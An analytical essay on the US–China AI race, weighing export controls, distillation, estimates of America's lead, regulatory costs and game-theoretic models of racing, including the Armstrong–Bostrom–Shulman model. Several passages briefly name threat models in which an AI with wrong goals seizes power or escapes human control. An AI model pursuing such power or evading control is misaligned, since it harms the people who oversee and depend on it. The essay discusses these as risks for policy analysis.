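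DeepSeek's releases of December 2024 and January 2025 had a much bigger effect on investors. The company claimed to have trained its model for about $6 million, when American companies were spending tens of millions. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day, according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that writes about careers and AI risk. The $6 million covered only the final training run of the V3 model, at an assumed rental price for the chips, and left out earlier research and failed experiments.

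The effect on American prices is harder to establish. DeepSeek's V3 cost 48 cents per million tokens in Epoch AI's data and was briefly the cheapest model at its level on two tests. Six weeks later Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored higher on both and cost 18 cents. Google may have been responding to DeepSeek, but it was already competing on price, since it had been selling a weaker Flash model for 13 cents since May 2024.

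Chinese models have since become popular in many countries, including the United States, largely because they are free, but they bring in little money. 80,000 Hours puts the combined revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Revenue understates their influence, since a business that runs a free model on its own machines may pay the developer nothing and still stop buying from an American company. But revenue does affect how long Chinese developers can keep up the pressure on American companies. Alibaba can fund free models from its other businesses, whereas a start-up needs investors who will keep accepting losses.

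### Did export controls make Chinese developers more efficient?

If a shortage of chips forced Chinese engineers to find cheaper methods, the rivalry lowered costs in a way Washington didn't intend. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution writes in The Freedom Frequency that Chinese engineers are trying to make up for the shortage with better algorithms and chip-making. DeepSeek's models performed well with few chips, and Chinese developers have published many of their models, so others can benefit.

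However, copying may explain most of what looks like ingenuity. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that China should be about twice as far behind as it is, judging by computing power alone. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) closes roughly half the gap. If both are right, distillation accounts for nearly all of China's unexpectedly good performance, and scarcity explains little of it. Both estimates are rough, and a developer still needs skill to use distillation well.

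American companies also have reasons to economise on computing power. Amazon does not expect to meet all its customers' demand for it this year or next, so a method that halves the computing needed for a task is valuable in the US too. A better test would compare how fast Chinese and American developers improved their efficiency before and after the October 2022 controls, excluding gains from distillation.

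The controls may also weaken Chinese price competition. Developers need chips to serve customers as well as to train models, so a company short of chips can't take much business from OpenAI however low its price. Open weights partly remove this limit, because American hosting companies can run a Chinese model on chips that its developer isn't allowed to buy.

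## The argument that the United States must race

Techno-optimists do not defend the rivalry only by pointing to cheaper and better products. They also make an argument from security, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Very capable AI will give lasting power to the country that leads in it.
2. A Chinese lead would be much worse than an American one.
3. China will not slow down if the United States does.
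4. Safety rules would cost the United States time that it does not have.
5. So the United States should race, and avoid such rules.

The argument needs all four premises. If AI gives no lasting power, the country that comes second can catch up. If a Chinese lead would be no worse than an American one, it matters little who wins. If China would slow down when the United States did, neither country has to race. If safety rules cause little delay, the United States can have both the rules and the lead. The argument also needs a fifth premise, that racing is less dangerous than losing, which most versions leave out.

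### Who makes the argument

Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who co-founded a16z, made this argument bluntly in a 2023 essay. "The single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance," he wrote (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). He proposed that companies build AI aggressively and governments stay out of their way, according to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*. He thought this would sacrifice little safety. Andreessen (2023) compares fears of murderous AI to the plots of films and argues that AI is not alive, so it has no goals and cannot want to kill anyone. Rendall and colleagues call this a mistake, because developers already train systems to pursue complicated strategies, and a system can do that whether or not it has any experiences.

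Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave a much more detailed version in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 manuscript *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage, and he expected China to compete hard for it once its leaders understood this. Lawfare noted that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his forecast.

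David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, relied on the fourth premise when he said that the US was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." 80,000 Hours, which quotes him, objects that he also pushed to loosen the limits on Nvidia's sales abroad. The two positions are compatible if winning means, as Sacks has said, that the world runs on American technology. But a country can lose market share and win it back, so competing for it doesn't explain why every month should count.

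Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins is the first premise with no supporting argument. Rendall and colleagues also quote him as saying that the United States will stay ahead. If he is right, the fourth premise looks weaker, because a country sure of its lead has some time to spare.

House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 15 September 2026 that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China, and that AI companies can regulate themselves. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, cites Reuters for his remarks. A moratorium would stop development altogether, so Johnson's warning gives little reason to oppose a duty to test models or report accidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also wanted to stay ahead of China, but said AI companies should be accountable for what they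 create, which leaves room for rules.

Aschenbrenner differs from the others most sharply in valuing the lead for the safety measures it would allow. He thinks superhuman systems may be hard to control, and that developers may have to stop for six months at a critical moment or put a large share of their compute into safety research. In his view, they can do so only if no rival is close behind. He hopes for a lead of about two years, and says that two months would leave "no margin at all for safety". A six-month stop would use up nearly all of America's estimated lead of about seven months. He also wants much stricter security at AI companies, so he can't oppose every rule that burdens them.

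Rendall and colleagues doubt that the government would use a lead this way. They point out that the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people intend. A government that fears China can also always find a reason to save the lead for later, because nobody will know for certain which month is critical.

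### Would a lead bring lasting power?

Aschenbrenner supports the first premise by arguing that if AI systems can do the work of scientists, the leading country could run billions of them day and night and get through decades of military research in a few years. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, when the American-led coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, perhaps even against a nuclear power, because swarms of tiny drones could find and disable its missiles.

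Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison depends on how fast AI research goes. At ten times the ordinary pace, which is roughly what he expects, a two-year lead would be worth 20 years of progress, matching the coalition's technological lead over Iraq. A seven-month lead would be worth as much only if research went about 34 times as fast as usual. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be decisive if AI improves itself quickly enough, but that is a more extreme forecast than the one behind his comparison. Iraq, unlike China, also had no nuclear weapons.

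In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum give more reasons for doubt. If AI advances through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might overwhelm one at level 15 but not one at level 29, so a decisive advantage may require a much longer lead than either country is likely to get. They cite Ding and Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think it rather unlikely that AI will quickly bring military dominance. Armies need large numbers of weapons, which factories take time to make. Aschenbrenner replies that robots would soon be building the factories.

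A country that falls behind can also steal the leader's model. AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only the fifth level would keep out the most capable governments. Aschenbrenner agrees that this is a danger, so he wants strict security at the companies.

If theft fails, the country that is behind could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. This is a problem for anyone who uses the first premise to argue for racing, because the more firmly both governments believe that the loser will be permanently at the winner's mercy, the more reason the country that is behind has to attack while it still can. Aschenbrenner himself expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous". Rendall and colleagues are less sure, since politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to attack a nuclear power. But they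 note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think either country might do the same to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

Finally, a country has an advantage only while its people control the systems that provide it. Very rapid self-improvement could turn a lead of months into a decisive one, but it would also leave the least time to check each new system. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, this shortage of time makes it more likely that nobody ends up in control. The first premise is therefore most plausible in the same circumstances that make racing most dangerous.

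### Would a Chinese lead be much worse?

Andreessen says China's leaders see AI above all as a way to control their population and want to sell other governments the means to do the same. His example, Fortune (2023) reports, is security cameras, an industry in which Chinese companies are among the world's leaders. Fortune also reports his impression that officials in Washington become much more eager to help American AI companies once someone mentions China.

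Aschenbrenner explains why such control might be hard to reverse. Dictators have always depended on soldiers who can refuse to fire, police officers who can look the other way and generals who can stage a coup. A ruler whose robot soldiers and police always obeyed would not need these people, and could use AI to check every citizen for disloyalty. No dictatorship has been permanent so far, but this kind might face almost none of the threats that ended earlier ones.

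He admits that he doesn't know what the Chinese government intends, so he judges it by its record, including mass surveillance, the detention of a million Uyghurs and the suppression of freedom in Hong Kong. He also says he doesn't know what the right values are, and his case doesn't depend on American values being right. He wants societies to keep their ability to experiment and correct their mistakes, which they would lose under a permanent dictatorship.

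Much of this argument applies to any country. Obedient machines would also free an American president from depending on soldiers and officials, and Rendall and colleagues object that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. Aschenbrenner's defenders can reasonably answer that the danger is smaller in the United States because it starts with elections, courts and a free press. But this answer turns the second premise into a claim about probabilities, and it assumes that those institutions would work well during a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect racing to encourage secrecy, which would make it harder for the public to hold anyone to account.

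An American victory might also do little for people in China. Their government could watch them nearly as well with models seven months behind the world's best. Once an American victory is certain, Aschenbrenner would have America promise not to interfere in China's affairs in return for China accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous weapons. Under that deal, the Communist Party could go on using AI against its own citizens. The case for an American win therefore has to rest mainly on what China might do to other countries.

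A hostile state with a decisive advantage would be a grave threat to the United States whatever that state's system of government, and this may be reason enough for America to race out of self-interest. But a Chinese strategist can say the same about America, so by the same reasoning, both countries should race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish this argument from the moral claim that America ought to win for the world's sake, which requires showing that America would use its power much better than China would.

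All of these comparisons assume that the winner can control the AI it builds. If it can't, it matters much less which country wins. A ruling party determined to keep power has a strong reason not to build AI it can't control, but its officials may hide bad news from their superiors, as Soviet officials did after Chernobyl.

### The choice as a payoff table

The argument for racing treats the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better if they cooperated. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show it with payoffs like these. The first number in each cell is America's payoff and the second is China's. The numbers only rank the outcomes for each country.

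| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **America races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, America gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, America gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and China faces the same choice, so both race and each gets 2, when each would have got 3 if both had held back.

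Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first accept the argument's main assumptions, including that AI could bring a decisive advantage, and then change the payoffs in three steps. The table shows one country's payoff in each outcome.

| Outcome | Argument for racing | Racing is more dangerous | The prize is less certain | Cooperation is worth more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
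| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AI could cause a catastrophe in several largely independent ways, which lowers the payoff for a mutual race. A system with the wrong goals could seize power. A person could use an obedient system to do the same. A frightened rival could start a war. Rapid change could wear down institutions until they collapsed, or competition could lead people to hand over more and more decisions to machines. Reliable control of AI systems would solve only the first problem. The others need laws, agreements and new institutions, which take time to set up.

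Supporters of racing reply that safety research also needs fast AI progress, because researchers learn most from studying advanced systems and may need AI's help to make still more advanced ones safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one arrives. Testing also helps only if developers can stop when they find a danger, and stopping is hard for a country that is racing.

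After this first change, the choice is still a prisoner's dilemma, but with a worse result. The second change reflects the doubts about whether a lead would be decisive. Racing alone is now worth no more than mutual restraint, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. But on their numbers, racing still never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the rival races, so a cautious government would still race.

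Their case therefore depends heavily on the last change, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because countries that cooperate can reduce the dangers and perhaps also the risk of war. Game theorists call the resulting situation a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but if one goes off after a hare, the other catches nothing. Each country now does best to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races, so its choice depends on whether it trusts the other to hold back.

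If the numbers were real quantities, America should hold back whenever the chance that China would do the same was above a third. If mutual restraint were worth 3.5 instead of 5, that chance would have to be above two thirds. So how much trust America needs depends on how much cooperation would achieve. Trust is scarce in China too. Qi quotes a Chinese telecoms analyst who dismisses American talk of slowing down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

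Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what the United States should do if China were certain to race regardless. They think that case is unrealistic, partly because American restraint would make China less likely to race. Whether China would actually hold back is a separate empirical question.

### If both sides fear catastrophe more than losing

In the payoffs above, a mutual race is still better for each country than letting its rival race alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention in a footnote that this could be wrong, since human extinction may be much worse than a rival's decisive advantage. If a mutual race were worth minus 1 to each country and losing were still worth 0, the United States would do better to hold back when China races.

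The best US response if China holds back depends on the other payoffs. With the numbers from the argument for racing, a country still does better by racing alone than by joining in restraint. The result is a game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each would rather swerve than crash, but would much rather the other swerved. A government might then try to look determined to race to frighten its rival into giving way, and if both did this, they could end up in the race each wanted to avoid. With the numbers that allow for cooperation, racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint, so holding back is best whatever the rival does.

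This answer assumes that a second racer adds a lot of danger. If China could destroy the world by racing alone, America would not be safe if it stayed out, and joining might add only a little risk while improving its chance of winning. But if two racers push each other to go faster, as the sceptics expect, the second adds a lot of risk.

Aschenbrenner doubts that a shared fear of AI would be enough for a treaty. He argues that governments that take AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that being a few months behind could mean being behind forever, so each will be tempted to break the treaty and afraid that the other will do so first. Some officials may not even consider catastrophe the worst outcome. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and a co-author, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that similar thinking could lead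 officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

### How much danger is a better chance of winning worth?

A worked example with illustrative numbers shows how much depends on this ranking. An American win is worth 1, a Chinese win 0.5 and a catastrophe 0. Without racing, the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, and if the world avoids one, America has a 60 per cent chance of winning and China 40 per cent. Racing raises America's chance to 90 per cent but may also raise the risk of catastrophe.

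If the world avoids catastrophe, holding back is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 on average, and racing is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Holding back has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, so its expected value is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Racing has a higher expected value only if its own chance of avoiding catastrophe is above 0.72 ÷ 0.95, or about 76 per cent, so its risk of catastrophe must be below about 24 per cent.

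The limit changes a lot with the value of a Chinese win:

| Value of a Chinese win | Racing pays if the risk of catastrophe is below |
|---|---|
| −0.5 (worse than catastrophe) | 58% |
| 0 (as bad as catastrophe) | 40% |
| 0.5 | 24% |
| 0.8 | 15.5% |
| 1 (as good as an American win) | 10% |

Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is can still disagree about whether to race, because the decision also depends on how bad they think a Chinese win would be. Someone who thinks it would be as bad as extinction should accept a risk of up to 40 per cent to prevent it, while someone who thinks it would be nearly as good as an American win should accept almost no extra danger.

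The example favours racing in one respect, because it assumes that America can raise its chance of winning by half. If China sped up in response and America's chance rose only to 70 per cent, the limit with a Chinese win at 0.5 would fall from 24 to about 15 per cent. Nobody can say with much confidence whether a real race would fall above or below such a limit. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to humanity's survival or that it poses none.

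## How far ahead the United States is, and what regulation would cost

Whether the United States can adopt safety rules without losing its lead over China depends on how long that lead is and how much the rules would shorten it. Politicians often cite figures for both, usually without explaining where they come from.

### How to measure the lead

The usual way to measure the American lead is to take the best Chinese model on a given day and see how long ago the best American model had the same score. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests and adjusts for their difficulty. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

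Other estimates of the general lead are similar. Dan Wang gives six to nine months in The Freedom Frequency, and 80,000 Hours gives six and a half months. Newer figures come from tests of particular models. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, covers a model that Zhipu released in June 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports on tests of the same model's hacking skills. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 measured the lag of Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July, on two indexes.

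| Comparison | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | 7 on average | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight and closed models, January–May 2026 | 4, or 6 with a stricter rule | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| Kimi K3, Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 | scaling01 |

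The figure for open-weight models is a fair guide to China's position, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. But the four-month estimate relies on a generous matching rule. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model must score higher outright, the lag grows to six months. In the same data, open models are eight points behind on the index. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so eight points is about seven months of progress.

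The lag also depends on the task. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short hacking problems, each of which tests one skill. It was almost seven months behind on a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI has fewer of these long tests and treats them as weaker evidence. In 2025, AISI found lags of six to ten months, so the gap in hacking seems to have narrowed. It may widen again, because two American models released in April 2026 made unusually large advances. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 was still well behind the leading American models when the British and American institutes tested its ability to exploit software flaws.

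Kimi K3 also prompted the Axios headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), which was nearly true on the Artificial Analysis index. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of that index, and scaling01 thinks it is a better measure of everyday usefulness than of general ability.

Similarly, Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) reports a gap of only 2.7% between the best US and Chinese models in March 2026. But a small difference in scores can represent many months of progress. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 scored only about 5% higher than GPT-5, which was more than eight months older.

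The real lead may be longer than most of these figures. Chinese models do relatively well on public tests, which developers can train for. CAISI found GLM-5.2 six percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on a public software test, but 36 points behind on one that CAISI had kept private. The private test may be harder, so training for the public test may not explain all of that difference. American developers also keep some models in-house for months before release, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lead.

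All these estimates describe the past. A government may care more about how long China will take to match today's best American model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match it around March 2027, a lag of 11 months. That forecast assumes that Chinese progress stays on trend.

### What the compute ratios count

Estimates of America's advantage in compute vary even more. Scott Alexander's 2025 Astral Codex Ten blog post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, gives one ratio for the computing power the two countries already had and another for what they would add the next year.

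| American compute relative to Chinese | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 7 times | Total capacity, with no method given | The Freedom Frequency |
| 10 times | Each country's existing stock in 2025 | Astral Codex Ten |
| 16 times | What the top developers can use, including what Chinese ones rent abroad | ChinaTalk |
| 31 times, or 10 with smuggling | Forecast additions in 2026 | Astral Codex Ten |
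| About 50 times | What each country makes | 80,000 Hours |

The last ratio is the largest because it leaves out the chips China gets from elsewhere. Chinese companies buy some American chips legally, smuggle others and rent many more in foreign data centres. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

The ratio of 16 is the most useful for comparing models because it measures the compute that developers can train on. It would rise if the American rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres cut off much of the rented supply. According to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, a senior engineer at Alibaba said that American developers have 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese developers.

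The Institute for Progress estimates that an advantage of 16 to one should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. This rough conversion gives some idea of how much a rule would shorten the lead.

### What disclosure and testing would cost

Alexander argues that safety rules cost too little to decide the race. He looked at the main American safety bills of 2025, which would require the largest developers to publish their safety policies and the rules their models follow, and to protect whistleblowers. Developers would also have to test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results to the government.

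He estimated that the tests would cost $25 million, based on the budgets of two non-profits that do similar work. He expected OpenAI to spend $25 billion to $75 billion on training GPT-6, so the tests would add 0.1% at most. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of 1%. He allowed another 1% for what campaigners might ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. If the United States could otherwise train a model 10 times as big as China's best, the extra 2% would reduce that to about 9.8 times.

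Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. On that assumption, adding 2% to costs would set the United States back three to six days.

He compares this with selling China advanced chips, which could cut the American advantage from 10:1 to about 2:1. On the same assumption, that would shorten the American lead by at least eight months. The US government has since approved sales of one powerful Nvidia chip, although 80,000 Hours reports that the Chinese government told its companies to hold off buying it.

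Alexander also thinks safety rules could help the United States stay ahead. Better security at AI companies would keep out Chinese spies and help contain dangerous systems, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. A modest rule might also prevent an accident and the much harsher rules that could follow.

The weakest part of Alexander's estimate is that it converts delay into money. A richer developer couldn't shorten a compulsory three-month testing period, and Sacks's remark that every month counts is about time. None of the requirements Alexander lists is a fixed waiting period, so this doesn't refute him, but his 1% figure doesn't apply to a rule that imposed one.

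Alexander's figure for GPT-6's training cost is also a guess. If training cost $2.5 billion, the same burden would be 10% of the total instead of 1%, and the United States would lose two weeks to a month. He concedes that ten rules that each added 10% to the cost of training could tip a close race. Together they would double that cost, which on his assumption about compute would set the United States back roughly four to seven months, or between half and all of its present lead.

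He is more worried about rules for the people who use AI. Colorado's original 2024 law, for instance, would have made schools, hospitals and businesses assess their systems for discrimination every year and let people appeal decisions. Large developers can easily pay for a few more tests, but a small business might decide not to use AI at all. That would slow adoption, which a compute ratio doesn't measure.

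The cost of liability is harder to estimate than the cost of disclosure or testing. If developers had to pay for damage their models caused, the cost might range from little more than insurance for a careful company to bankruptcy for a careless one. Much of this would be a transfer rather than a new cost, since the victims would otherwise bear the loss. Liability could still affect the race if a Chinese developer published its weights and stayed beyond the reach of American courts, because its American competitors would be paying for risks that it could ignore.

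### If the United States slowed down

America's measured lead is about half of what its compute should provide. ChinaTalk attributed most of the difference to fast-following in a December 2026 analysis.

Chinese AI developers are an estimated six to seven months behind those in the United States. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation saves them about 6.5 months, equivalent to having four times as many chips. ChinaTalk puts the total benefit of following US developers slightly higher, because Chinese developers also save on training data and pick up ideas through blog posts, gossip and theft. On these estimates, China would be about 13 to 14 months behind without this help.

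More efficient Chinese methods could also explain why China is only slightly behind. The author finds this unconvincing, because American developers can run more experiments and soon benefit from any good Chinese method.

Suppose an American company finishes and releases a model in January, and a Chinese company matches it in August. If the American company instead held the model back until July for safety tests, the Chinese company would have nothing to copy until then and would need until February or March of the next year to match it. Customers would still see a gap of seven or eight months between the two releases, but America's lead, measured from when each company finished its model, would grow from seven months to 13 or 14.

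In practice, the Chinese company would probably catch up sooner, because it could combine half a year of its own work with what it learned from July onwards. Knowing that something is possible also helps. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, though little about it was public. A delay would have less effect if the developer announced its results before releasing the model.

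Delays also work less well if distillation matters less than ChinaTalk thinks. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, argues that distillation gives reasoning models a useful start but is far from the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* similarly calls the effect of the campaigns that Anthropic reported "very mixed". If copying saved only two months in the example, the Chinese company would match the model by October, and the visible gap would shrink to three months. But the American company would still have built its model nine months earlier. Delayed releases therefore threaten sales much more than they threaten the underlying lead, unless lost revenue slows development. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose some revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese competitors.

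Limits on compute are different because they slow American development. The Institute for Progress estimates that halving American compute would set developers back a little over three months, about half the lead, and that cutting it to a quarter would set them back six and a half months, nearly all of it. The actual loss might be smaller, because China would have less to copy as it caught up. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on inputs would erase a good part of the lead but probably not all of it.

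That conclusion is less certain for a ban on using AI to automate AI research. If automation doubled the speed of research and only China used it, a seven-month lead would disappear in seven months. China would first need models good enough to do the work and enough chips to run them. However, ChinaTalk finds that Chinese models are closest to American ones in coding, which is most of what AI research involves. If AI can speed up research that much, this ban would be the most dangerous of the rules considered here for the United States to adopt alone.

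There is now some evidence that Chinese progress falters when American companies block distillation, which would strengthen the argument for slowing down. Anthropic and OpenAI have started hiding their models' full reasoning and detecting attempts to extract it, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this cut the data taken by 90% to 99%. Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites an unnamed source who partly blamed the new safeguards.

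The new restrictions on rented chips took effect the same month, so any later delays could have either cause. Kyle Chan told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that blocking distillation would mainly slow updates to existing models, while losing rented compute would do more damage to new flagship models. Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least a year if it loses all its overseas compute.

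The safeguards also have gaps. Resellers in China offer access to American models through foreign accounts. Even when a model's reasoning is hidden, Chinese developers can run the code it writes, keep what works and train on it. But if the safeguards do hold, release delays would prevent less distillation, so they would do less to hold China back and would reduce America's visible lead more.

### How large a lead would be enough

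People in Washington told Qian that they would be more comfortable with pacing if the United States were further ahead. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, none had a clear answer. She concludes that they will always want a bigger lead. Amodei has said the lead should be "as large as possible", which doesn't specify when slowing down would become acceptable. People still say that China is catching up, although tests over the past year have consistently shown it behind.

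Aschenbrenner hoped for a lead of two years. But ChinaTalk estimates that America would be only 13 to 14 months ahead even if China could copy nothing. If the same relationship between compute and time held that far, a two-year lead would require about 170 times as much compute as China has. Anyone who insists on a two-year lead before accepting any pacing is therefore unlikely to accept it soon.

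Optimists can answer that test scores omit much of what makes China a serious competitor. Wang writes in The Freedom Frequency that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, ten times as much as the United States. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that China leads in research publications and robots. Alexander favours safety rules but takes this danger seriously. He imagines America's better model answering questions in a data centre while a slightly weaker Chinese one helps to run factories, schools and drones. On this view, the United States needs its lead in models to make up for weaknesses elsewhere.

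Qian replies that most of these strengths, including spare electricity and talent, won't produce better models while China is short of chips. Of 100 Chinese-born researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese developers pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have less compute for experiments. She also doubts that China's surveillance system gives it an advantage in data, since developers in both countries do their basic training mostly on the same, largely Western internet.

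Wang once expected China to win in the end because of its strengths in power, research and industry. He now doubts this because the gap in compute keeps widening, and he thinks Chinese chips will take at least another decade to approach the best American ones.

The point about adoption is harder to dismiss, because using AI well doesn't require the best model. The founder of a Chinese education company told AFP that the new chip rules had barely affected businesses like his, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Few of them train their own models, and those that do can manage without the most powerful chips. China could therefore keep gaining ground in adoption even if its best models fell further behind.

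However, this is a poor argument against testing frontier models. An American hospital can adopt an existing model while a developer tests the next one. If adoption decides the contest, rules on AI users and public hostility to AI matter more than testing requirements. Wang reports that 84% of Chinese respondents to a Stanford survey were optimistic about AI, more than double the share of Americans. In the 2026 midterm elections, candidates who campaigned against data centres won races for senator or governor in states including Texas and Ohio.

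## Why racing developers may cut safety: the basic model

Developers choose how careful to be, and sceptics claim that rivalry leads them to take less care than they would all like. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how this could happen. The paper was first released as a report by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, appeared in a journal in 2016, and is still the starting point for much later work.

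### How the model works

In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's s is also the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, a disaster ruins every team.

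A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins safely, and at 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. An American official who valued a safe Chinese win half as much as a safe American one, and saw no value in a disaster, would have an enmity of 0.5.

The higher µ is, the more capability matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 10, teams usually differ in capability by several points, and a team that drops all its precautions gains only one point. If µ is 0.5, the weakest team can beat the strongest by dropping its precautions if the strongest is careful.

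Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only with safety below s − D, so winning is worth less than s − D to it. If it loses, it gets (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI works with probability s. The runner-up therefore has no reason to challenge when

s − D ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = D/e, or complete safety if D is larger than e.

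With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. On average the leader gets 0.6 and the runner-up 0.3. If both were completely safe, they would get 1 and 0.5, so both would be better off. But if only the leader were completely safe, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.7 and get almost 0.7 on average instead of 0.5. The leader cuts its own safety so that the runner-up has nothing to gain by doing this.

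Averaging over all the leads that could occur gives the overall risk of disaster when µ is at least as large as e:

risk = 1 − [µ / (e(n + 1))] × [1 − (1 − e/µ)^(n + 1)]

If µ is 2 and enmity is 1, the risk with two teams is 1 − (2/3) × (7/8), or about 42%. With five teams it rises to 67%, because the best two of five are usually closer together. Lowering enmity to 0.5 with two teams reduces the risk to about 23%. The model is more useful for showing what makes the risk rise or fall than for forecasting it, since nobody knows the real value of µ.

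The model gives some support to Aschenbrenner's hope that a long American lead would allow more work on safety, because a leader far enough ahead can take every precaution and still win. Fast-following could be dangerous because a rival that copies quickly keeps the lead, D, small. Greater political hostility, a higher e, makes the leader cut more precautions even if nobody's technology changes.

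### Knowing where rivals stand

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. Their formulas give these risks for µ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
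| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

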